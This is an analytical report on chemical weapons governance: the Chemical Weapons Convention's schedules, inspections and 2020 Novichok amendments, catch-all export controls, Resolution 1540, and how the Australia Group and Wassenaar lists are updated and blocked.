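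In 2024 the inspectors recorded no "uncertainties", the most serious kind of finding in the annual report. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and after 108 the inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration. Errors in declarations sent three teams to plants that were not subject to inspection. The inspectors took and analysed samples on only six of the 200 visits. The inspections look like a competent audit of paperwork, and they deter declared plants from making undeclared chemicals, but they can't reveal much about a plant that a government has hidden. The treaty provides for challenge inspections in such cases, but no state has ever requested one.

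States often submit their annual declarations late. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 72 states that met the deadline of 31 March 2026, four fewer than a year earlier. Twenty-five states missed the previous year's deadline and submitted their declarations afterwards, Kuwait almost a year late.

### Chlorine and chloropicrin

Chlorine was the first gas used on a large scale in the First World War, and industry makes it by the tens of millions of tonnes. On a plain reading it fits the criteria for Schedule 3, but it isn't on any schedule. It contains no carbon, so it isn't a discrete organic chemical either, and a plant that makes only chlorine has nothing to declare.

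The Annex gives no reason for omitting chlorine. Production volume alone can't explain it, because industry also makes phosgene, which is listed, by the million tonnes. The negotiators probably regarded chlorine as obsolete because armies had moved on to deadlier gases well before 1918, a view Syrian forces later disproved by using it as a weapon. Listing it would also have achieved little. A chlorine works that reports its output in thousands of tonnes could lose a few dozen cylinders without any visible change in the figures. The cylinders could also come from a waterworks, which produces no chlorine and so would not have to declare under Schedule 3.

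Chloropicrin fits Schedule 3 better. Armies used it in the First World War, farmers now fumigate soil with it, and far fewer plants make it. Under Schedule 3, large producers must declare their output, and exports to the four states outside the treaty need a certificate. The listing does nothing to restrict Russia, a state party whose troops have used chloropicrin in Ukraine, according to Dutch military intelligence findings in IDSA's *Chemical and Biological News* (2025).

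### Overlap with the Australia Group's list

The 51 Australia Group precursors that are on no schedule are subject to export licensing but not to the Convention's declarations and inspections for scheduled chemicals. Sodium fluoride is one of them. If it were on Schedule 3, every plant making more than 30 tonnes a year would have to file declarations with the OPCW, mostly about production for toothpaste. Australia Group controls apply only when somebody exports the chemical, so the Group can list common substances that would overwhelm a system of factory inspections.

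Most of the chemicals that are on the treaty's schedules but not on the Australia Group's precursor list are finished poisons, such as chloropicrin and phosgene. A company in an Australia Group country can therefore export either one to another state party without a licence under the Group's list or permission under the treaty, unless its own government has added a control.

When a chemical such as thiodiglycol is on both lists, a licensing officer in an Australia Group country reviews a sale before it happens and asks who the buyer is. Under the treaty, the same sale to a state party appears only in national totals the following spring, without the buyer's name. An exporter in a country outside the Group, such as China, needs a licence only if national law requires one.

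## Rules for items that appear on no list

A 500-litre reactor in common stainless steel isn't on any Australia Group list, and chlorine isn't on any Chemical Weapons Convention schedule, yet a weapons programme could use either. None of the three systems relies on its list alone. The Convention bans any toxic chemical held for a forbidden purpose. Members of the Australia Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement have agreed to require licences for some unlisted goods when they learn of a worrying use.

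### The general purpose criterion

The Convention's rule is called the general purpose criterion. Article II of the treaty, as the OPCW publishes it, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Such chemicals and their precursors are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and even then their types and quantities must fit the purpose. The permitted purposes are:

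- peaceful work, such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including riot control

OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention does not define a chemical weapons purpose. The treaty lists the permitted purposes and forbids all others, so its drafters did not have to foresee every poison or every way of using one.

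A plastics factory's 50 tonnes of chlorine for making PVC is not a weapon, because the purpose is industrial, chlorine is the right raw material and 50 tonnes is a modest stock for such a plant. Suppose an army unit then takes ten tonnes of it and says it will disinfect the drinking water of a camp of 200 soldiers. That purpose is permitted and chlorine does disinfect water, but the quantity is far too large. At five milligrams a litre and 100 litres a day for each soldier, the camp needs about 37 kilograms a year, so ten tonnes would last more than 270 years. An investigator could reject the unit's explanation on the quantity alone, without finding an order to attack.

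If the unit had taken only 40 kilograms, the quantity would fit a permitted use. But if it then fixed the cylinders to bombs, the chlorine would become a chemical weapon even before anyone dropped them. A bomb casing specifically designed to release the gas is also a chemical weapon, even if it is stored separately.

Tear gas, which many governments hold, is an example of how the criterion works. It is a riot control agent, which the treaty defines as an unscheduled chemical with irritant or disabling effects that soon wear off. The treaty allows police to use it on a crowd but prohibits armies from using it as a method of warfare.

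The criterion covers a new poison as soon as it exists, whether a chemist or an AI system designed it, but it does not help anyone find the poison. The delivery of chlorine to the army unit, for example, would not appear in any declaration to the OPCW.

### Catch-all controls

A ban on bad purposes doesn't give exporters a procedure to follow before goods leave, so governments use catch-all controls, which require a licence for an unlisted item when its likely use or user raises concerns about weapons. Under the Australia Group's guidelines, an exporter needs a licence if officials tell it that an item may be intended for chemical or biological weapons activities. If the exporter itself becomes aware that an item is intended for such activities, it must notify the officials, who decide whether to require a licence.

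Officials can thus act on a possibility, but an exporter has to report only what it is aware of. The guidelines don't require a firm to report a customer it merely suspects.

Wassenaar's members adopted a similar procedure in 2003, reprinted in a compilation of best-practice documents (Wassenaar Arrangement, 2018). It is much narrower, applying only when the destination is under an arms embargo and the goods are for a "military end-use". The embargo must be either a binding one from the UN Security Council or a regional one that the exporting state accepts. As a permanent member of the Security Council, Russia can veto a UN embargo against itself, so the procedure covers exports to Russia only through regional embargoes such as the EU's.

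Each member also writes its own definition of military end-use. Wassenaar suggests defining it as use in conjunction with an item on the member's own munitions list, which would cover bearings for a tank but not food for its crew. EU law goes further and includes machinery for making military goods.

The EU's rule also applies to components for military items that left an EU country without permission, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Dual use export controls*. Someone who has smuggled out a military vehicle, for example, should not be able to order its spare parts without restriction.

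American law requires more of the exporter. A firm needs a licence for any item under American export jurisdiction, listed or not, if it knows that the item is for chemical or biological weapons. "Knowledge" includes awareness that this use is highly probable, and the government can infer it from a firm's deliberate avoidance of the facts.

| | Uses that trigger the rule | What the exporter must hear or know | What follows |
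|---|---|---|---|
| Australia Group guidelines | Chemical or biological weapons | Officials say the item may be for such a use, or the exporter is aware that it is | A licence requirement if officials raised the matter; otherwise officials decide whether to impose one |
| Wassenaar statement | Military use in a destination under an arms embargo | The same | The same |
| EU law | Chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; military use under an embargo; parts for military goods exported without permission | The same, but in 16 countries grounds for suspicion are enough | The same, but suspicion in those 16 countries means a licence requirement |
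| US law | Chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; missiles; some military uses | Officials inform the exporter, or it knows, which includes awareness of a high probability | A licence requirement |

### Suspicion in Italy and in Germany

The 16 countries in the table come from the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026), which sets out how member states have used their options under the common law. Italy, Sweden and Austria are among those that require a licence as soon as an exporter has grounds for suspecting a forbidden use. Belgium does so only in Flanders and Wallonia. Eleven countries, including Germany, France and the Netherlands, have not adopted the rule.

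Suppose an Italian firm and a German firm each receive an order for the stainless-steel reactor. If the buyer mentions in an email that it plans to make a nerve agent, both firms must tell their governments. If the buyer only refuses to say what the reactor is for, offers to pay in full in advance and declines the usual installation, the firms have only grounds for suspicion. In that case the Italian firm needs a licence, but the German firm may ship unless officials have told it otherwise.

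Rules for brokers, who arrange sales between other parties, also vary by country. Fifteen member states have extended their controls on brokering unlisted goods beyond the common minimum, and 12 have not. The Dutch government also requires permission to broker any of 37 chemicals to Iraq, whoever the buyer is. It presumably uses a list for Iraq because checking a chemical's name is easier than establishing what the buyer intends to do with it.

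A buyer can exploit these differences because the Australia Group's no-undercut rule doesn't cover catch-all refusals. The group's guidelines only encourage members to tell one another about such refusals.

### What exporters and officials can know

Wassenaar publishes 35 questions, last amended in 2018, to help firms recognise suspicious orders. They cover such points as whether the customer seems unfamiliar with the product, whether a freight forwarder is the stated end user, and whether the installation site is in an area of strict security. A yes is a reason to investigate further and perhaps call the licensing authority, but it is not meant to rule out a sale.

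Honest companies would also answer yes to many of the questions. A young company with a new and unusually good product, few customers at home and a first enquiry from an unknown foreign distributor would answer yes to at least five. It is also the sort of firm least able to investigate. Wassenaar's 2011 guidelines on company compliance recommend a senior officer for export control, screening of each transaction, regular reviews, staff training and an archive. They allow for the size of the firm, and suggest as an extra that the responsible unit be independent of sales. That may not be possible in a firm of six people, where the person seeking the order may also have to screen it.

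A customs officer can check a crate's contents against a control list, but can't tell by looking at a standard pump whether it is going to a dairy or a nerve agent plant. Officials need a tip, intelligence about the buyer or an honest exporter to know which crate to open. Unlisted components have reached Russian weapons factories even though governments knew in general terms what those factories needed.

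Software and know-how are even harder to control, because nothing passes through a port. SIPRI notes that enforcement depends on methods such as audits with digital forensics, and that some companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters. Brockmann nevertheless wants the Australia Group to rely more on controls without lists for these intangible transfers, and to explain the limits of lists more openly. The case for this is good, since a list can't describe every useful piece of advice. But governments would then depend more on exporters' knowledge, which is hardest to check for intangible transfers.

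### Lists of buyers

Governments can name the buyers they are worried about, so that exporters can check a name rather than rely only on their own judgment of what a buyer intends. The American Entity List, for example, names foreign companies, institutes and individuals, and exporters need a licence to send many of them even goods that are on no control list.

Large companies can automate that check. DHL, a delivery company that operates in more than 220 countries and territories, screens its shipments, customers and vendors against lists that include UN, American and EU sanctions lists, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). A buyer can evade a simple name check by founding another company, so officials have to keep adding names to the lists.

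Lists of buyers also make it easier to use export controls as punishment. China has imposed end-user restrictions on European companies and presented them as a response to arms sales to Taiwan. But SIPRI points out that the restrictions came one day after the EU announced sanctions on Chinese firms it accused of supplying Russia's arms industry. A control that applies to one named buyer is hard to tell from a sanction.

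### How often governments use catch-alls

Nobody can say exactly how often governments use catch-all controls. The best European figures are in the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), which covers 2024. Individual licences for "other/non-listed items" came to €3.2 billion, or 9 per cent of the value of all individual licences. This category combines unlisted goods with others, so licensing of unlisted goods could be substantial, but its value can't be determined from this figure.

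Data on refusals are even less informative. Member states reported 487 refusals in 2024, worth €0.2 billion, but the report does not separate those for unlisted goods. Any count of refusals would also leave out sales that firms dropped after a telephone call from the licensing office, and these may be the rule's most common success.

The controls appear to depend heavily on the exporters themselves. The member states had the equivalent of 415 full-time staff administering the controls and carried out 1,353 compliance audits. More than 12,000 exporters were using the EU's general licences alone. A firm that sells only unlisted goods has no reason to register for such a licence, so the authorities may not know it exists. Reported infringements of all kinds rose from 192 in 2023 to 270 in 2024, and penalties rose from 122 to 144.

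### Resolution 1540

Unlike the two regimes' rules, Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted in 2004, legally binds every state. States may not help non-state actors such as terrorist groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and they must adopt and enforce laws to stop such actors from obtaining them. WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal ‘shows Security Council flexibility’* (2022) reports that the Council extended the monitoring committee's mandate until November 2032.

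The duty includes controls on exports and end users. The resolution defines the materials that states must control by reference to existing treaties, arrangements and national lists, rather than through a list of its own, so a state that wants to comply usually starts from the supplier groups' lists. The resolution mainly targets non-state actors, while the supplier groups also guard against governments.

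Implementation is uneven after more than two decades. In August 2025, the committee's chair reported considerable progress, though short of full implementation, according to a United Nations meeting record. By March 2026, 157 of the UN's 193 members had named a national point of contact, according to UNODA, but a state can do this without passing a law. Six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the South-East Asian regional association, had enacted export control legislation. Costa Rica was still drafting its national action plan in April 2026. Some governments are now writing catch-alls into their first general export control laws. In Kenya, *The Strategic Goods Control Bill, 2026* would allow controls on unlisted items over weapons concerns.

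In March 2026 the committee had only six of its nine experts, according to Security Council Report (2026), an organisation that follows the Council's work. The Council had not yet agreed on who would chair the committee that year. By then the committee had published its first technical guide to national export controls, which is voluntary, and states were updating their national records for a full review in 2027.

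### A boundary drawn by item and by purpose

These rules complicate the idea of partitioned governance, in which a government marks off the dangerous domain in advance. All three systems define what is controlled partly by item and partly by purpose. The same stainless-steel reactor is subject to control when a weapons institute buys it but not when a dairy does.

If an item such as a reactor is listed, the exporter must apply for an export license, and an official checks the buyer even if nobody suspects anything. If it is unlisted, no official checks the buyer until somebody knows or suspects enough to raise a concern. A government that takes an item off its list gives up the routine check, but it can still stop a particular sale if it hears of the sale in time.

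## How the chemical schedules are amended

Adding a chemical to a schedule subjects it to routine checks, since the general purpose criterion already forbids poisoning people with an unlisted chemical. The schedules did not change from 1997 until June 2020, when states added four entries to Schedule 1, three for the nerve agents known as Novichoks and one for an unrelated group of chemicals. States made these additions only after somebody had used a Novichok in the English city of Salisbury.

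### The procedure in Article XV

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* provides two ways to change the treaty. An ordinary amendment is very hard to pass. A third of the members must support holding a special conference, a majority of all states parties must vote for the amendment with none voting against, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it. Changes to the schedules avoid all this. They follow a simplified procedure, in paragraphs 4 and 5, that otherwise applies only to administrative and technical changes in the annexes:

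1. A state party sends the proposed text to the OPCW's Director-General, who passes it on to all members. The Director-General can't propose a change.
2. Within 60 days of receiving the proposal, the Director-General evaluates what it would mean for the treaty and its operation.
3. Within 90 days of receipt, the Executive Council recommends that members adopt or reject it, and explains why.
4. Members have 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation becomes final, whichever way it went.
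5. If any member objects, the proposal goes to the next session of the Conference of the States Parties, the yearly meeting of all members. The Conference tries for consensus and can otherwise decide by a two-thirds majority of those voting.
6. The Director-General notifies members of the result. An approved change takes effect for all of them 180 days later, unless the Council or the Conference chooses another period.

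One government can therefore delay a change to the schedules but can't veto it. In the Australia Group or Wassenaar, it could block a new entry. An unopposed proposal takes effect in about a year even if everyone uses all the time allowed. An objection can add most of another year, because the proposal must then wait for the Conference.

### Why Novichoks were on no schedule

Novichok, Russian for "newcomer", is a loose name for several families of nerve agent that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) reports that Western governments knew of them by the 1990s but didn't raise them in the treaty negotiations. Naming the agents might have exposed intelligence sources, and it would have alerted other states to a new class of nerve agent worth pursuing. The treaty opened for signature in 1993 without listing them.

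The secret soon got out. SIPRI cites a 1995 account by Vil Mirzayanov, a whistleblower who had worked as a chemist in the Soviet programme, and his later memoir described the agents' chemistry. After that, secrecy protected much less, but governments maintained it. The United States classified the agents as top secret for years, according to an article on the website Law in Action. Koblentz says in the article that Western countries wanted to limit the information to avoid proliferation. "People were worried about a Pandora's box", he says, because a listing might force them to regulate the ingredients as well, at a cost to the chemical industry. Governments also had reason to be wary of amending the schedules at all, because nobody had done it before and any member can answer one proposal with another, as Russia later did.

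Secrecy also left the OPCW's own scientists with little evidence. The governments best able to argue for listing the Novichok agents didn't want to discuss their chemistry. Kelle's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* describes how the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, considered the agents in 2011. The published descriptions contradicted one another, and the board had no data that could confirm any of them. It still lacked such data in 2018, when the Director-General asked it for advice and asked governments to share what they knew. Only Russia publicly acknowledged replying, and it sent scientific papers and patents that it had already cited to suggest that Western states had invented the agents.

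### Two rival proposals

The attack of 4 March 2018 poisoned the former Russian agent Sergei Skripal and his daughter. On 30 June a discarded perfume bottle containing the same chemical poisoned two people in nearby Amesbury, one of whom, Dawn Sturgess, died. OPCW teams confirmed what the chemical was and that it was not on any schedule.

Diplomats began discussing changes to the schedules within weeks of the attack. Guatemala asked about Article XV on 4 April. Two weeks later Russia, the state Britain blamed for the attack, recommended that the Director-General draft a change. But only a member state can start the procedure, and Kelle writes that the states calling for action hadn't fully understood this. On 16 October, 226 days after the attack, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a joint proposal to add two large families of Novichoks to Schedule 1.

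Russia submitted its own proposal 45 days later. It had five parts:

- narrow versions of the two families in the joint proposal, which made up the first two parts
- a single further Novichok
- two families of carbamates, nerve agents of a different chemical class, which the United States had studied during the Cold War but never made into weapons
- a group of 14 compounds that some publications had described as Novichoks

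The carbamates were probably included to make the point that schedules naming the products of a Soviet programme should also name those of an American one.

| Step | Time allowed | Joint proposal | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | | 16 October 2018 | 30 November 2018 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 60 days from receipt | 14 December 2018 (day 59) | 29 January 2019 (day 60) |
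| Council's recommendation | 90 days from receipt | Adopt, 14 January 2019 (day 90) | Reject, 25 February 2019 (day 87) |
| Objection | 90 days from recommendation | Russia, 9 April 2019 | Burundi, 9 April 2019 |
| Conference decision | Next session | Adopted, 27 November 2019 | Adopted without the fifth part, 27 November 2019 |
| Entry into force | 180 days from notification | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

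The Council recommended the joint proposal by consensus. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not oppose it. Russia had submitted its own proposal as a package of five parts, and it failed in the Council because of the fifth. The OPCW's staff had found that this part did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1, though most delegations were content with the other four.

Russia then objected to the joint proposal five days before the deadline. On the same day, Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's proposal, which kept that proposal under consideration. Without an objection, the joint proposal would have taken effect around October 2019, so Russia's objection delayed it by about eight months.

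In those months Russia suggested merging the texts, but the three sponsors insisted that the Conference decide on each separately. In September Russia dropped the fifth part. By the time delegates met in The Hague that November, nobody openly opposed either proposal, according to daily reports in the CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019). Although the delegates were arguing bitterly about Syria and about who should investigate chemical attacks, they adopted both proposals together by consensus. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the decision on the joint proposal, mentions Salisbury and Amesbury but neither Russia's alleged role nor the word Novichok. The new entries took effect 600 days after the first proposal and 826 days after the attack.

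### Families of chemicals

Two of the new entries, like some of the original ones, cover families of molecules. An entry that allows ten different attachments at each of four positions on a molecule would cover 10,000 molecules, including any that no one has ever made.

One of the original family entries, on Schedule 2, already covered a few of the molecules in the 2018 proposals, and those moved up to Schedule 1. The joint proposal was unusually broad, covering about 300 billion possible molecules by an estimate Kelle gives. That estimate leaves out some kinds of variation that would raise the number. Russia's versions of the same two families would have covered seven molecules.

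The broad wording makes it hard for a weapons maker to evade the list by slightly changing a listed molecule. It also partly addressed the old worry about publicity. The sponsors had to give an example for each family, and the examples they chose appear nowhere in the earlier literature on Novichoks. They could say that the Salisbury poison belonged to one of the families without identifying it.

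Russia complained that families this wide might include chemicals that aren't very toxic. That would matter a good deal if industry used the chemicals, but the Scientific Advisory Board had found no commercial source or use for any of the families it reviewed. A more practical difficulty is that officials can't look up a family in an index. The examples in the joint proposal have no known registry number, and to tell whether a molecule is covered, somebody has to compare its structure with the wording of the entry, which a chemist can do quickly but a customs officer generally can't. Researchers have proposed software to do this, but governments would first have to test and accept it.

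The other two entries are narrower. One covers only the single compound from Russia's third part, so its close relatives are not on the schedule. In April 2020, Costanzi and Koblentz recommended extending that entry to a whole family, adding another family that Mirzayanov had described, and surveying the known carbamates, many of which fall outside the new carbamate entry. The OPCW found that the nerve agent used to poison Alexei Navalny that August was unscheduled, although it combined features of several chemicals listed that June.

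All four entries cover finished agents, not their precursors, so the listing did not bring the precursor regulation that had worried governments. The Australia Group later added Novichok precursors to its export control list, but it named them individually, which leaves room for the substitutions that the schedules' family entries were meant to prevent. Walker (2021) pressed for further action on both agents and precursors in *Next Steps in Strengthening Controls Over Novichok Agents and Precursors*, a statement to that year's Conference from the Arms Control Association, an American non-profit.

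### What the listing changed

States that make the new Schedule 1 chemicals for protective work must now declare the facilities and admit inspectors. Listing also affects what inspectors may look for. They can use the OPCW's reference data on an unscheduled chemical only if the inspected state agrees, as restated in an OPCW (2025) decision. A government hiding work on such a chemical would presumably refuse.

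The new rules did not cover facilities that no longer existed. In April 2018, a month after Britain accused it, Russia announced that it would demolish the institute at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichok work began. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that if the building was gone by June 2020, Russia would not have to declare it. Russia also had an innocent reason to close the site, because it had recently finished destroying its declared stockpile. Whatever the motive, the amendment procedure gives states more than a year's notice, so they have time to clear a site before new rules take effect.

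Listing a chemical can't do much to prevent assassinations, because a murderer needs far less than the 100 grams a year that a research laboratory can make without declaring it.

Countries have updated their national laws at different speeds. The changes needed no ratification and took effect for every member at once, but the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) records them as in force for Canada, one of the three sponsors, on 5 February 2021. Thailand was still consulting on a draft rule for the four entries in May 2026, according to the trade news service ChemRadar (2026).

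### Evidence of adaptation, or of delay

The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) says the treaty's success should be measured partly by its "capacity to adapt to new challenges and risks". Costanzi and Koblentz also saw the new entries as a sign of the treaty's strength. This view has some merit. The procedure worked as written under great political strain, and the state accused of the attack joined the consensus. The best evidence for it is that states listed the carbamates although nobody was known to have used them as weapons.

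States added Novichoks to Schedule 1 because of the Salisbury poisoning, and added the carbamates as part of a settlement over Novichoks. The 600 days of procedure were a minor delay compared with the quarter of a century between the treaty's opening for signature and the first proposal to list Novichoks. For most of that time, governments had the knowledge and a workable procedure to list them but preferred not to.

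The 2019 decision was also about as easy as such cases get. The chemicals had no commercial use, so no industry stood to lose much. Russia denied ever having developed the agents and could accept their listing without giving up much. A proposal to move a common industrial chemical to a stricter schedule would have neither advantage, and no one has tested the procedure on such a chemical. The decision is evidence that states can agree after a shock, but weaker evidence that they will keep the schedules current.

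No state appears to have proposed another change to the schedules since then, despite the Navalny poisoning and the gaps that specialists had identified. Epibatidine, the frog toxin that five European governments say killed Navalny in prison in 2024, is a further test. Russia's envoy to the OPCW argued that such toxins belong under the Biological Weapons Convention and "cannot be a subject of discussion within the OPCW", according to Meduza's *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note* (2026). This argument is weak because Schedule 1 has included two natural toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, from the start.

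A proposal to add epibatidine to Schedule 1 would require a decision on Russia's argument. In March 2026 the five governments instead asked the Council to seek clarification from Russia, a separate procedure that does not change the schedules. The next Conference opened on 23 November, according to the Times of Oman's *Oman participates in Conference of States Parties* (2026). Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) from The Hague covered a different dispute, over the chemical weapons that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War.

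## How the Australia Group and Wassenaar lists are updated

The Australia Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement decide by consensus, so any participating state can block a change to their lists, whereas the Convention's members can outvote an objector. But the two regimes aren't bound by the treaty's formal waiting periods, and they revise their lists far more often than the Convention's members have revised the schedules.

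### A proposal in the Australia Group

Suppose a member government finds that a weapons programme abroad has been buying an unlisted chemical, and wants the Group to list it. The Australia Group publishes four factors that members weigh when they add, change or remove an item:

- whether anyone has used, made, sought or acquired it for chemical or biological weapons
- whether it has significant potential for such use
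- whether a control would hinder weapons work, or could reasonably be expected to
- whether governments could apply and enforce the control at a reasonable economic and administrative cost

The factors aren't exhaustive, and the Group assigns them no weights. Because potential misuse counts as well as past misuse, members can list an item before anyone has turned it into a weapon. A reluctant government will probably object that controlling a common chemical creates a lot of paperwork, but the Group listed sodium fluoride anyway. The factors don't mention whether countries outside the Group sell the same item, but Brockmann writes that governments consider this, and it clearly affects whether a control would hinder anyone.

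The government's specialists can make their case at the New and Evolving Technologies Technical Experts' Meeting, the Group's main technical body. The Group used to convene experts only when a meeting had a technical subject on its agenda, but later made the body permanent. The proposal then goes to the Implementation Meeting, where licensing and policy officials decide by consensus whether to change the list. Their decision usually stands without approval from the plenary, the annual meeting of all delegations, which settles policy questions.

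Members usually meet once more each year between plenaries, hosted by a volunteer. They have sometimes adopted list changes at that time of year through a silence procedure, in which a text becomes final unless someone objects before a deadline. A government with slight doubts must then either object in its own name or let the text pass.

In February 2015, for example, officials recommended adding diethylamine, an industrial chemical with many ordinary uses, to the Australia Group's precursor list. They also recommended adding two viruses to the pathogen list and adopting new wording on biological safety cabinets. Members then adopted the recommendations by silence, meaning that none of them objected.

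The Australia Group met in Prague in January 2026, between plenaries. Its chemical equipment list is dated 12 March, so members evidently reissued it without waiting for the June plenary in Paris. After that plenary, the chair announced updates to the lists "in response to the changing threat landscape" but didn't say what they were, so exporters have to compare the old and new lists to find out. Participants had also discussed new ways of producing chemicals, the convergence of chemistry and biology, and the benefits and risks of artificial intelligence.

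Outside observers often complain that a body that meets at most twice a year can't keep up with new technology. Brockmann thinks some of the delay is reasonable. An unsettled technology is hard to describe, and governments don't want to lose trade or research partnerships over one whose risks they haven't yet agreed on. Many prefer to warn companies and rely on catch-all controls in the meantime.

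### Wassenaar's yearly cycle

Wassenaar's members revise their dual-use list, which has more than 1,000 items, every year. National specialists in the Experts Group discuss the lists and prepare recommendations for the plenary, which normally meets in Vienna in December. According to the Wassenaar secretariat, members keep their deliberations strictly confidential. A proposal that fails in December has to wait for another cycle. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, says that adding a new technology can take up to three years.

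The December 2025 plenary removed the sensors and underwater lights that members no longer consider military, and otherwise mainly adjusted existing entries. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions imaging sensors and cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and paragliders, ceramic composites, and lasers, including types that car makers and shipyards often use. It describes no changes for quantum computers or chipmaking tools. The secretariat also publishes a summary of the changes each year, which makes Wassenaar's revisions easier to follow than the Australia Group's.

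Wassenaar members scheduled their next plenary for December 2026 in Vienna, where they planned to mark the regime's thirtieth anniversary. The December 2025 lists were still current in late November 2026.

### The wait for national law

Australia Group and Wassenaar decisions don't affect exporters until a government changes its own rules. American exporters did not need a licence for diethylamine on Australia Group grounds until 7 June 2016, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of the February 2015 Australia Group (AG) Intersessional Decisions* (2016) took effect, sixteen months after officials had recommended the control. The same rule changed the controls on freeze-drying equipment, as the Australia Group plenary had agreed a year earlier, in June 2015.

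Some decisions took longer to implement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of the Australia Group (AG) November 2013 Intersessional Decisions* (2015) added the November 2013 recommendations to American rules in June 2015. The United States took even longer to implement Wassenaar's 2013 entry on intrusion software.

The American government can also act quickly. WorldECR's *BIS implements Australia Group changes* (2020) describes a rule that added 24 precursors, equal to about a quarter of the present list, four months after the meeting that dealt with them. The rule took effect ten days after the Novichok entries joined the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, so officials may have been in more of a hurry than usual.

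| Decision | Took effect in | Date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia Group, November 2013 | United States | 16 June 2015 | 19 months |
| Australia Group, February 2015 (diethylamine) | United States | 7 June 2016 | 16 months |
| Australia Group, February 2020 (24 precursors) | United States | 17 June 2020 | 4 months |
| Missile regime, March 2024 | European Union | 15 November 2025 | 20 months |
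| Wassenaar, December 2024 | European Union | 15 November 2025 | 11 months |
| Wassenaar, December 2025 | European Union | 20 November 2026 | 11 months |
| Wassenaar, December 2025 | United Kingdom | Early December 2026 (planned) | 12 months |

The EU's delay comes partly from combining different regimes' changes into one update, which holds back the earlier ones. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) shows that the missile regime's March 2024 list went into the same package as Wassenaar's December 2024 list. The EU's procedure adds two or three months, during which the European Parliament and the Council may object. According to the European Commission's dates, each of the six list updates it adopted between 2021 and 2025 was published 63 to 91 days after adoption.

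The EU can skip that wait for an urgent change. On 3 May 2022 the Commission removed Russia from the destinations that exporters could supply under the EU's general licences, and published the change the next day. The usual pace is therefore a choice, which is defensible for small changes to entries on paragliders but less so for a chemical that a weapons programme is trying to buy.

The November 2026 update, Delegated Regulation 2026/2288, followed the usual timetable. The Commission announced it on 14 September, and it was published on 19 November, the day before it took effect. Britain now makes its own changes. In October, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade told firms in its *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) to expect the regimes' 2025 decisions to take effect in early December, if ministers and Parliament approved.

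Until a country adopts the new list, a buyer can read it online and place an order there. Officials in that country could stop the sale only with a catch-all control. Agreement in Wassenaar can take up to three years and national law about another year, so a new technology could stay free of licensing for four years after somebody first proposes a control.

Close relatives of a listed chemical can take much longer to be added. Dipropylamine differs from diethylamine only in having longer carbon chains, but the United States began controlling it eight and a half years later, in December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024) introduced that control and also added automated peptide synthesisers.

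### What Russia has blocked

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, some proposals have failed no matter how long members discussed them. SIPRI reports that Russia has vetoed new list entries in all three regimes it belongs to: Wassenaar and the groups for missiles and nuclear goods. The entries blocked in Wassenaar include several major proposals. Because members keep their discussions secret, no public record shows exactly which texts Russia blocked or its stated reasons. The clearest signs are quantum computers, semiconductor technology and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), which other members discussed in Wassenaar and then controlled on their own.

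Russia hasn't blocked every change to the Wassenaar lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) describes a plenary held nine months into the war. Members still agreed that year to new controls on supersonic flight technology and a type of electric motor for submarines, and they have updated the lists every year since. Russia appears to accept technical maintenance and even some new entries, but to block controls on the technologies its adversaries most want to keep from it. CSIS likewise says Russia uses its membership to stop proposals that could harm its economic or security interests.

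The other members can't expel Russia. Wassenaar has no expulsion procedure, and removing a member would need the consent of all 42, including Russia. CSIS thinks Russia is unlikely to leave voluntarily, because membership gives it standing as well as a veto. An attempt to force it out could drive away other states that dislike the precedent.

### Controls adopted without Russia

Governments have instead adopted many of the blocked controls at home. Controls that several like-minded states adopt in parallel, outside a regime's consensus, are called plurilateral controls, and the wider idea of carrying on without Russia is called "Wassenaar minus one". France went first on 2 February 2024, with national controls on quantum computing and advanced semiconductors. Britain, Canada, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Japan, Norway and others introduced new national controls later that year.

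National governments could act quickly once they stopped waiting for consensus. The British government laid *The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* before Parliament on 11 March 2024, and they came into force three weeks later.

On 6 September 2024 the United States expanded its controls on quantum computing, chipmaking equipment, additive manufacturing and an advanced type of transistor, and created a licence exception for countries with equivalent controls. American companies can send covered items to those countries without applying for a licence. This gives other governments an incentive to copy the American controls, because their firms then get easier access to American equipment.

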